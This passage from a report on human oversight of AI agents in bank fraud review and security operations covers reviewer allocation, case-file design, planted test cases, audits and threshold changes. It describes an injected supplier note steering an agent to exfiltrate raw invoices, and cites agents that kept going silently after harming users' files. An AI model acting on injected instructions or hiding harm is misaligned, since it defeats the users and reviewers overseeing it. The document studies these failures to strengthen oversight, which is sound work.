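Cases that need a person by law or because of the value limit should get review places first, and the remaining cases must then meet a higher cutoff. If 100 of the 700 places go to account closures and payments above €5,000, reviewers can still read the top three rows of the ranking. If the mandatory cases alone exceed 700, changing the cutoff will not help, and the bank has to add reviewers or take on less of the work that creates those cases.

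Criminals could exploit a price that rises with demand by sending hundreds of moderately suspicious payments to fill the queue, so that the agent releases others it would normally have sent to a reviewer. At a price of €12, the agent releases €100 payments with a p of up to 12% instead of 5%. The bank can cap the price and call in extra reviewers when the price reaches the cap. The value limit should stay the same however busy the reviewers are.

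### Matching cases to particular reviewers

The calculations so far treat all reviewers as equally good. Learning to defer is a method that also estimates how likely each person is to decide a given case correctly and assigns the case accordingly.

Assigning every case to the best reviewer would overload that person. Suppose Anna catches 95% of both stolen-login frauds and investment scams, while Ben catches 90% of the stolen-login frauds but only 50% of the scams. If there is one case of each type and each reviewer can take only one, Anna should take the scam, even though she is also better at stolen-login frauds. If both cases are fraudulent, they then catch 1.85 of the two on average, compared with 1.45 if they swap cases.

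Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, published two early studies of this problem that set realistic limits on reviewers' time. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset, built because few real ones recorded several people's decisions on the same cases. It contains a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Some of the analysts rely heavily on the software's score, some consider fewer details, and some wrongly reject older applicants more often. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take in a batch and makes some analysts absent.

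Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) then introduced a method called DeCCaF in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping within each analyst's workload limit. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a bank normally has.

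DeCCaF was tested with nine simulated analysts in six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of missed fraud and false alarms. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, though the paper does not tie that figure to a single alternative. The reduction ranged from about 1% to 15% compared with the best alternative in each scenario. In one scenario, where false alarms cost the least, DeCCaF was not clearly better than assigning cases at random.

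The experiment is only a partial guide for a bank. The analysts and the software each had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, so the results show the benefit of choosing who gets which case, but not of choosing how many cases go to people. The simulated analysts' errors also followed a formula based on the details of each case. Real reviewers may tire or become less careful when fraud is rare, so their mistakes are probably harder to predict.

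Alves and colleagues also point out that the best analysts may appear to perform worse if they receive the hardest cases. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare analysts fairly and collect fresh data on how well each one decides.

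## Presenting the case so that the reviewer decides

Even the best reviewer for a case depends on what the agent sends. If the reviewer sees only an amount, a score and two buttons, they must either repeat the agent's investigation or trust it.

### What the file should contain

The reviewer needs to see the exact action the agent proposes, copied from the system that will carry it out rather than paraphrased by the agent. The case file should also include the consequences of approving and of refusing the action, and whether anyone can reverse them. A customer can resubmit a refused payment, though perhaps too late for her purchase, whereas the bank seldom recovers money it has sent to a criminal.

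The agent should present the evidence for and against fraud side by side, along with whatever it failed to check. An agent can easily write "no reports found" both when no other customer has reported the account and when the search for reports failed, although these are very different findings.

The file needs to include the reason for escalation, because the reviewer's task depends on it. If the agent's evidence conflicts, the reviewer has to weigh it. If the case resembles nothing in the calibration data, the agent's score means little. If the payment is simply above the value limit, the agent may be fully confident, and the reviewer is there to catch the rare expensive mistake. The file also needs to state the deadline and what will happen if nobody answers.

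### Rewriting a prompt for a €9,000 transfer

Suppose the bank's agent holds an ordinary transfer of €9,000 with a p of 0.01 and sends this prompt: "Transfer of €9,000 flagged. Fraud risk: LOW. Approve? Yes / No."

"Approve" could mean approving the payment or approving the hold. "Low" hides an expected loss of €90, and it gives the reviewer an answer before any evidence. A usable version, with invented details, might look like this:

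| Part of the file | What the reviewer reads |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Release or refuse a transfer of €9,000 from a customer to a kitchen firm. The bank is holding the money. |
| Reason for review | The amount is above €5,000, so the agent may not decide. |
| If you release it | The money leaves today, and the bank will probably not get it back if this is fraud. |
| If you refuse it | The customer keeps her money and can order the transfer again, but she may lose her place in the firm's schedule. |
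| Signs of fraud | The receiving account is five weeks old. She has never paid it before. Her largest payment in the past year was €2,400. |
| Signs that it is genuine | She used her usual phone. She paid the same firm €150 by card last month. |
| Not checked | Nobody has asked her how she got the account number. |
| Time left | Decide by 16:00 tomorrow. If nobody does, the agent will refuse the transfer and offer her a prompt review. |
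| Choices | Release, refuse, or phone the customer first |

Each fact should link to the record it came from. The longer version also helps the reviewer work out what to ask. An established firm with a five-week-old account may have changed banks, or a criminal may have emailed the customer a false invoice in the firm's name. One phone call could settle which happened, but the original prompt gave the reviewer no reason to make one.

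### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Coding agents' approval prompts often leave out the consequences. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it led to harm.

In 105 of the reports, the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, which the user can't learn by reading the prompt more carefully. The reports came mostly from public issue trackers, where people post problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often such prompts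 mislead users.

Reviewers also can't rely on the agent to describe a command's effects in the prompt. In 68% of the cases of harm or attack where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that lets the command run but keeps its changes provisional. The user sees which files the agent actually created, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so the system requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject it.

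Similarly, an agent in a SOC could run a proposed firewall rule against yesterday's traffic and show the analyst which connections the rule would have blocked.

### Stating the consequence of several steps

Sometimes even a full description of the next action is not enough for a reviewer to judge it, because the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

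Their approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient, taken from a recorder that the agent cannot alter. Just above the buttons, one sentence states the combined effect: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The sentence links to the events that support it, and the screen marks any gaps in the record. The screen does not call the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

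In their study, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
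| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from 20 fewer harmful approvals per hundred to four more. Reviewing the arranged facts took no longer than reviewing the log.

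For a €100 payment, the bank's condition for using a reviewer is that the catch rate minus the share of genuine cases the reviewer stops is more than 30 points. For these volunteers, that difference rose from 37 points with the short description to 62 with the fullest screen. Results from volunteers judging invented requests are a poor guide to the bank's actual figures, but they suggest that rewriting a prompt can improve a review as much as finding a much better reviewer.

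The new screen did not help when the harm came about through several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the new screen. In a separate test, the monitor that supplies the facts missed 13 of 120 violations, and reviewers do not see the consequences it misses. Hossain and colleagues did not test the effect of a wrong summary, which could be worse than no summary.

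The monitor was also allowed to block actions by itself, including those it could not assess. In 120 runs, harmful actions carried out by one agent fell from 52 to six, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. This supports letting code block clear violations and sending people the cases where the record is incomplete.

The relevant history for a payment is often a series of transfers. When a romance-scam victim tries to make a sixth payment, this time of €900, the prompt should include "this would bring her payments to this account to €5,400 in six weeks", because €900 alone looks unremarkable.

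### Showing or withholding the agent's verdict

Withholding the agent's verdict would prevent the false reassurance that misled analysts in Bono's trial, but it would also remove the help that correct verdicts gave.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what to tell people about cases an AI had passed to them because it was unsure. They asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images, some with the AI's prediction, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with both and some with neither. The AI was right on exactly half of the images.

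With no information about the AI, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people expected a hard image and concentrated. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%. Images that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too, so a correct prediction often matched what they already thought, while a wrong one made a mistake more likely. Bondi and colleagues doubt that this pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

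A later medical study gives a reason for caution about the note. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided on treatments for patients who might have any of three conditions. When the AI was likely to be wrong about a condition, it either showed its prediction or displayed "the model defers to you".

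| Decisions where the AI was likely to be wrong | Correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. When the AI reported nothing about a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that this was not what a missing report meant. A security agent could cause the same mistake by reporting on malware and stolen passwords but leaving "data theft" blank. Making the analyst answer each question separately might help, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own, because the clinicians did that too.

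Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked a broader question: which cases should the AI decide alone, and what should people see on the rest? Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with an AI giving a calibrated probability. They first measured how accurate 1,501 people were at each probability. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people did worse than if they had simply followed it, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. A second experiment compared several ways of dividing the work:

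| Who decides | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, seeing its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases helped, but showing people the model's probability for the cases they handled added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. An August 2026 revision estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model alone would get 86.4% right, and passing the 13.9% of statements it is least certain about to people would raise that only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Human review can therefore lose most of its value as agents improve, even when the agent is still unsure of some cases.

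Both experiments suggest that people add most when the AI is unsure, and that seeing its prediction helps them little in those cases. The experiments differ on whether showing the prediction does harm. The form of the prediction may explain this, since Bondi's participants saw only "animal" or "no animal", while Agarwal's saw a probability such as 50%, which favours neither answer. In Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar's related work on radiologists, the best design also gave most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by the AI.

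The tasks differ greatly from security work. Nobody had designed the photographs or statements to deceive, most participants were amateurs, and both studies scored the two kinds of error equally. For a bank, releasing a fraudulent payment can cost hundreds of times as much as stopping a legitimate one. The division of decisions that maximises accuracy is therefore wrong for a bank, although the finding about what to show reviewers may still apply.

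A reasonable default for the bank is to show the reviewer the evidence and the true reason for escalation first, and to reveal p after the reviewer has recorded a view. The €9,000 file should not give uncertainty as the reason, because the agent was not uncertain. The file should also draw on a fixed set of checks, whatever the agent concluded, because hiding the agent's verdict achieves little if the agent lists seven signs that a payment is genuine and one sign of fraud.

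### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how analysts use an agent's files in real work. Two doctoral students joined a university's SOC as first-tier analysts for 14 months and built an agent that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the closing report. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them. During the last four months, experienced colleagues could use it if they wished. The study covers 108 of their tickets, 100 of which came from three people.

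At first the agent reported its findings as text, and the analysts used it for only three tickets in four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The students then had the software attach a screenshot of each source it consulted, such as the page of a service that rates suspicious addresses, as analysts had always done in their own reports. Use soon rose, reaching nearly half of the SOC's tickets in the final four weeks, although the students changed other things in that time too.

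| What the analyst kept from the agent's draft | Share of 108 tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Some or all of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommended action | 69% |

The 91% shows that the drafts were useful, but not that anyone checked them, because an analyst who pastes a correct draft unread produces the same report as one who verifies every line. The analysts also saw the agent's reasoning before deciding, and nobody independently investigated the tickets to find out which verdicts were right.

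The changes to verdicts and actions are better evidence that analysts were thinking. One analyst caught an invented web domain by asking the agent where it came from. Analysts also knew things the agent did not, for example that students on a university network often set up the kind of connection that had triggered 15 of the alerts. But they deleted the agent's recommended action in 34 tickets and never added a stronger one. This pattern could reflect good local knowledge or a habit of closing tickets, and the study's evidence is not enough to determine which.

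Screenshots make a fact easy to check, since the language model cannot invent them, but they don't show that the fact is relevant. In one ticket, the alert's reference section linked to a known piece of malware as background. The agent looked the malware up, found a real page about it, and wrongly reported that the malware was on the computer. Each piece of evidence in a file should therefore come with an explanation of what connects it to the computer or payment under review.

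Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The estimate is based on what the analysts said, because no system recorded how long tickets took without the agent. One analyst's median time per ticket with the agent was 7.6 minutes, about half the 15 minutes they had estimated for manual work. Another's median was 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one.

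Suppose a better file cut the bank's review from six minutes to four, and its cost from €5 to €3.33. For a €100 payment with a p of 0.14, the €1.67 saving disappears if the reviewer's catch rate falls by 12 percentage points. The bank therefore has to know whether reviewers saved the two minutes by copying less data or by thinking less about the case.

### A first judgment and written reasons

The bank can ask reviewers to record a decision before they see the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some decided first and could then revise their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion or had to click to see it. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the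 suggestion and an explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

Experts are also still open to influence after making their own estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. They gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, whether or not it improved their answer, and it influenced them more under time pressure.

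If recording a first judgment adds a minute to a six-minute review, each reviewer decides 60 cases a day instead of 70, so the ten reviewers together decide 100 fewer. The bank can limit this loss by asking for a first judgment only on larger payments and account closures. It can also use the records to see how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the agent's answer, and whether the changes were improvements.

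Written reasons take a similar amount of time and are easier to fake. In the trial with causal-inference specialists, 77% of justifications repeated the agent's arguments. A reason is more informative if the reviewer writes it before seeing the agent's assessment, or has to name the fact that would most likely change the decision. Reviewers should have to write as much to release a payment as to refuse it, or they will learn to choose whichever option requires less writing.

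### A second approver

A second approver doubles the cost of a review, so the method suits only cases with a large expected loss. For the €9,000 transfer with a p of 0.01, a first reviewer who catches 80% of frauds leaves an expected loss of €18. A second, equally good and fully independent reviewer would remove €14.40 of that for €5. For a €100 payment with the same p, the second review would also cost €5 but would save only 16 cents.

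Independence is hard to achieve. Each approver may check less carefully, knowing that the other will check or already has. If this lowers each person's catch rate from 80% to 55%, the two together catch about 80%, even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. The bank then pays two people for the protection one careful reviewer would have given. Working in pairs did not reduce misses in Wolfe's experiments.

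Two people who read the same summary will also tend to make the same mistakes. Moehring told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and an AI's. Two approvers could likewise overlook how much their information overlaps, and treat their agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same sentence from the agent.

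The second approver should therefore not see the first one's decision, and the two should do different work. One could phone the customer while the other investigates the receiving account from the original records. The system should release the money only after both have entered a decision, and neither should be able to approve in the other's name.

A second approver also raises more false alarms. If wrongly refusing the €9,000 transfer costs €2,000, a second approver who stops one genuine payment in 100 adds nearly €20 in expected costs, more than the €14.40 saved. An objection should lead to a phone call or a senior reviewer instead of an automatic refusal. The bank could also save most of the expense by calling in a second person only when the first reviewer's initial judgment differs from the agent's, though this would miss every fraudulent payment that both judged genuine.

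## Testing the reviewers and revising the thresholds

The bank needs to know its reviewers' catch rate to set the review range. Ordinary work doesn't reveal this rate, because the bank may learn that a reviewer released a fraudulent payment only weeks later, or never. The bank can measure the rate sooner with planted test cases, which are known frauds that it puts into a reviewer's queue without saying which cases they are.

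### How airports test baggage screeners

Many airports use a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added item. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends the technique in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to keep people attentive when they supervise automated decisions.

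In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. With about 100 tests per person, 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance, such as getting easy images. That is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took an average of 214 tests.

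They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on projected images had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. The scores are useful for ranking screeners, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch.

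One possible reason is that some test images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners found a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat item to loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it had added the item to a bag.

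Screeners who learn to spot these flaws might look for them instead of for weapons, but the effect on scores seems small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that without badly aligned items, the miss rate at one airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Their estimate leaves out implausible scenes and screeners who remember an image from an earlier shift.

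Remembering the test images may matter more. Average scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, either because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. As scores neared the maximum, it became harder to tell good screeners from poor ones. A comparison that needed 93 tests per person in the first half-year needed 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score nears 90%, and to keep running covert tests, which also cover searches by hand.

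### Planting frauds in a payment queue

A bank can build test cases from frauds that customers have reported. It should change the names, dates and amounts consistently, then run each case through the agent so that the file looks like any other. If reviewers normally see the agent's assessment, the test file should include it, even when it is wrong. The bank should choose cases that the agent would refer to a person, because a reviewer who catches obvious frauds may still miss ambiguous ones.

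EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends testing reviewers regularly and recording their accuracy and speed, as long as the tests affect no member of the public and don't impair the reviewers' work. So during a test, the payment system must not act on the reviewer's decision, and a colleague has to answer the phone in place of the customer. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option.

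The bank can correct its thresholds long before it can judge individual reviewers fairly. If tests make up 3% of the queue, its ten reviewers decide 21 of them a day, which costs €105. After two working weeks they have decided 210. If they caught 168 of those, or 80%, the team's true catch rate is probably between 74% and 85%, which is precise enough for a first correction of the review range. A single reviewer gets about two tests a day and needs almost ten weeks to decide 100. Even then, a score of 80 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate from 71% to 87%.

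No law sets a pass mark for the reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the definition of "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. For its own decisions, the bank can use the minimum from its cost formula, which is 30% for a €100 payment if reviewers never stop a genuine one. Reviewers do sometimes stop genuine payments, so the bank should also plant some that look suspicious and count how many they stop.

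Tests can change the behaviour they measure. One in 1,000 payments above €5,000 is fraudulent, so a 3% test rate gives reviewers about 30 tests for every real fraud. That will probably make them more alert, so the measured catch rate holds only while the tests continue. Reviewers may also start to assume that anything suspicious is a test. The bank should reveal a test only after the reviewer has finished the whole case, including the phone call.

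### Auditing the cases the agent closed

Reviewers can't catch attacks that the agent never sends them, so somebody has to reinvestigate a random sample of the cases it closed alone.

Suppose a SOC reinvestigates 300 closed alerts and finds no attacks. If 1% of all closed alerts were attacks, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The SOC can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases, the figure used earlier. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of clean cases.

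When an audit does find attacks, the upper limit rises:

| Attacks found | Upper limit, 300 cases audited | Upper limit, 3,000 cases audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

At 45 minutes per alert, 300 cases take 225 hours and 3,000 take 2,250, which is more than a year's work for one analyst.

These limits hold only if auditors recognise every attack. If they miss one in five, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a rate below 0.125% instead of 0.1%. Auditors should work from the original records without seeing the agent's reasons. Including a few known attacks among their cases would discourage them from assuming every file is harmless and show how many attacks they miss.

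An audit's precision depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the percentage. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decisions as an example sampling rate. The bank's agent releases 9,250 of 10,000 payments a day, so a 10% sample would be 925 payments a day, more than all the bank's reviewers together can read. In a SOC whose agent closes 100 alerts a day, a 10% sample would take a month to reach 300 cases.

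### Finding rare attacks

An audit that finds no missed attacks can also be almost meaningless. Suppose one alert in 10,000 is an attack and the agent closes every alert. Only 0.01% of its closures are wrong, so a random sample of 3,000 will contain no attacks about 74% of the time. The audit would then support a miss rate below 0.1%, even though the agent had missed every attack. The miss rate here is the share of closed alerts that were attacks, so it doesn't measure what share of attacks the agent closed.

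Stratified sampling helps with part of this problem. The SOC divides closed alerts into groups and audits more alerts from the groups where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. For example, it might put alerts in a high-risk group if every search returned no results or if they involved personal data.

Suppose the agent closes 100,000 alerts in a month, of which 2,000 are in the high-risk group. Twenty of those 2,000 are attacks, as are ten of the other 98,000. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.3 attacks on average, and usually none. If the SOC instead audits 500 from each group, it should find about five. Each audited high-risk alert represents four in its group, so five attacks found there suggest about 20 in that group.

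The 500 clean cases from the routine group show only that fewer than 0.6% of its alerts are attacks, which could still mean almost 600 attacks in a group of 98,000. The SOC therefore needs to test the agent with planted attacks too. For instance, a testing team can log in to a dummy account from an unknown device, or copy a file of invented customer records to an outside server it controls. If the agent escalates all 100 such attacks, its miss rate for attacks of those kinds is probably below 3%. The result doesn't extend to techniques the team hasn't thought of, which is a reason to keep auditing real alerts.

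Audits come too late to protect anyone affected by the original decision, as the EDPS points out. They improve later decisions.

### Approval rates, decision times, overrides and queues

A bank also collects figures every day without running tests, and the approval rate is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose two reviewers each decide on 1,000 of the agent's proposals, and good filtering has left only 30 wrong ones in each set. The first reviewer reads every file, while the second refuses 3% of the proposals at random. If the first catches every error, both will have an approval rate of about 97%, even though the second will catch only about one error on average.

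| | Reads every file | Refuses at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals approved | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong proposals refused | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Correct proposals refused | 3 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Wrong proposals refused in a test with 20 planted | About 18 | 0 or 1 |

Only the planted test can quickly tell the two reviewers apart, because the bank doesn't know at the time which of the 1,000 proposals were wrong. Five planted cases would usually be enough for these two, but telling a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70% would take nearly 300 cases each.

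Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a test of this kind, and it made Claude Code's 97% approval rate much less reassuring. Each tester saw only one such command, so the result applies to the group and doesn't show which testers were careful. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Without such a test, nobody can tell how many of those recommendations the officers had checked.

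Very short decision times are the most useful to track. A reviewer who releases a payment after 20 seconds can't have phoned the customer. The bank should count such decisions instead of relying on the average, which a few long cases can keep high. A general fall in decision times is harder to interpret, because clearer case files also make reviewers faster. If reviewers still catch the same share of planted cases, the faster reviews are probably fine.

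Override accuracy is the share of a reviewer's disagreements with the agent that prove right. A reviewer who overrules the agent ten times and is right each time may be excellent, or may overrule it only when the mistake is obvious. The catch rate distinguishes these two cases. The bank also learns more about overrides that release a payment than about those that block one, because it seldom finds out whether a blocked payment was genuine.

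The age of the oldest cases in the queue matters more than the average age, because a queue with a median wait of two hours can still contain a transfer that has passed its legal deadline. If queue age is rising, the agent is referring more cases than the reviewers can decide, and the bank can add staff or raise the review cost used in the agent's calculations. A sudden fall also deserves attention, because reviewers may be approving everything to clear the queue.

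### Proposed remedies for declining attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Theirs is a position paper. It collects warning signs and remedies from earlier research and adds some new ones, but it tests none of them. The evidence for each varies a good deal:

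| Proposal | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Have people record a view before seeing the agent's | An experiment with meal photographs found that this and similar designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. |
| Plant known errors | Airport data support it as a measure of detection. |
| Watch for faster reviews or fewer overrides | Both signs have a basis in earlier research, but either can also have a harmless cause. |
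| Watch whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | New suggestion |
| Check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | New suggestion |
| Rotate people between tasks and enforce breaks | Indirect, from studies of declining attention |
| Have people regularly do the work without AI | Indirect, from signs of lost skill among doctors |

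Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss a planted error. A single miss isn't enough to justify retraining. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate who gets ten tests a week will miss about two, so the bank would retrain good reviewers most weeks. A break takes little time and could reasonably follow two misses in one day.

The paper also warns that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever the organisation measures. If the bank rewards long review times, reviewers can leave files open while they do something else. Planted cases are harder to game, but the pressure to game them remains, since some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The bank could use team results to set its thresholds and individual results mainly to offer reviewers help.

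The best evidence on rotation concerns how quickly attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. A payment review takes six minutes and involves more varied work, so the bank has no reason to copy that interval. It could instead move reviewers between referred payments and audits of released ones every two hours.

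The EDPS checklist recommends rotation too, along with periodic tests of how people decide without the system. Investigating one payment in 20 from the original records, or three or four a day, would keep each reviewer's skills in use. If the bank randomly assigns planted cases to be reviewed with or without the agent's file, it can also compare the results. If reviewers catch 80% of planted frauds without the file and 65% with it, the file is misleading them and the bank should rewrite it.

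### Learning only from escalated cases

Thresholds and models depend on past outcomes, but the agent's own decisions affect which outcomes the bank sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the selective labels problem. It has a long history in medicine, where researchers can misjudge a test's accuracy if only selected patients have the definitive examination.

Suppose a new kind of attack produces alerts that the agent scores at 1%, so it closes them all. If the SOC retrains the agent only on alerts that analysts investigated, the agent never learns about the attack. If the SOC also includes the closed alerts and labels them harmless, it trains the agent to score the attack even lower.

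An agent that learns only from escalated payments could also overestimate the risk of the rest. In the bank's calibration check, 25% of the payments worth reviewing were fraudulent, compared with 4% of all flagged payments.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payment company Stripe ran into this problem. Its first fraud model blocked suspicious card payments, so Stripe never learned which were fraudulent. A model trained a year later on the remaining payments did much worse. In PyData's summary of another Stripe talk, the speaker warns that new models trained this way would "forget" how to detect fraud.

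Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block 100,000. The company lets 5% of those through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds are among the payments the model allowed, so its catch rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. When the company retrains the model, it gives each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20.

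A better version lets through more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly any at the highest scores. The company then weights each payment by one divided by its chance of being let through, so it has to record that chance at the time.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) reached a similar conclusion about insurance claims in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. In their simulations, an insurer that always investigated the most suspicious claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, while one that chose claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, learned it correctly.

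A bank should be more reluctant than Stripe to deliberately release payments it suspects are fraudulent, because the money may be a customer's savings. It could limit such releases to small amounts and promise to cover any loss. Sending a random share of blocked payments to a reviewer is safer and costs €5 per payment, but the reviewer's verdict is less reliable than a known outcome. The random audits of closed alerts already supply the missing cases, provided that the SOC records each alert's chance of selection.

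### Changing a threshold

Suppose planted cases show that the bank's reviewers catch 80% of frauds. For a €100 payment, the upper end of the review range should then fall from a 75% probability of fraud to 37.5%, and the agent should block the payment without a review if the probability is higher than that. The bank can make this change in five steps.

1. **Run the new limit in the background.** Reviewers keep deciding as before, while the agent records what it would have done. In the calibration check's 10,000 payments, the new limit would move 200 from reviewers to automatic blocking.

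2. **Compare the outcomes.** Fraud reports arrive late, and Manapat allows about 60 days for them. Somebody also has to follow up the payments that reviewers refused. In this example, 97 of the 200 prove fraudulent and 103 genuine, which gives the €880 saving calculated earlier. But the new limit saves money only while stopping a genuine payment costs less than about €28.50, which makes the assumed €20 the figure to check before going further.

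3. **Change one limit, for some of the payments.** The bank applies the new upper limit to a random tenth of payments and leaves everything else alone. If it also changed the lower limit or the model, it couldn't tell which change had caused a difference. Random selection matters because fraud varies from week to week.

4. **Set an expiry date.** After three months, the old limit returns unless the head of fraud renews the new one on the latest figures. A new model should end the trial early, and the EDPS checklist recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the system changes.

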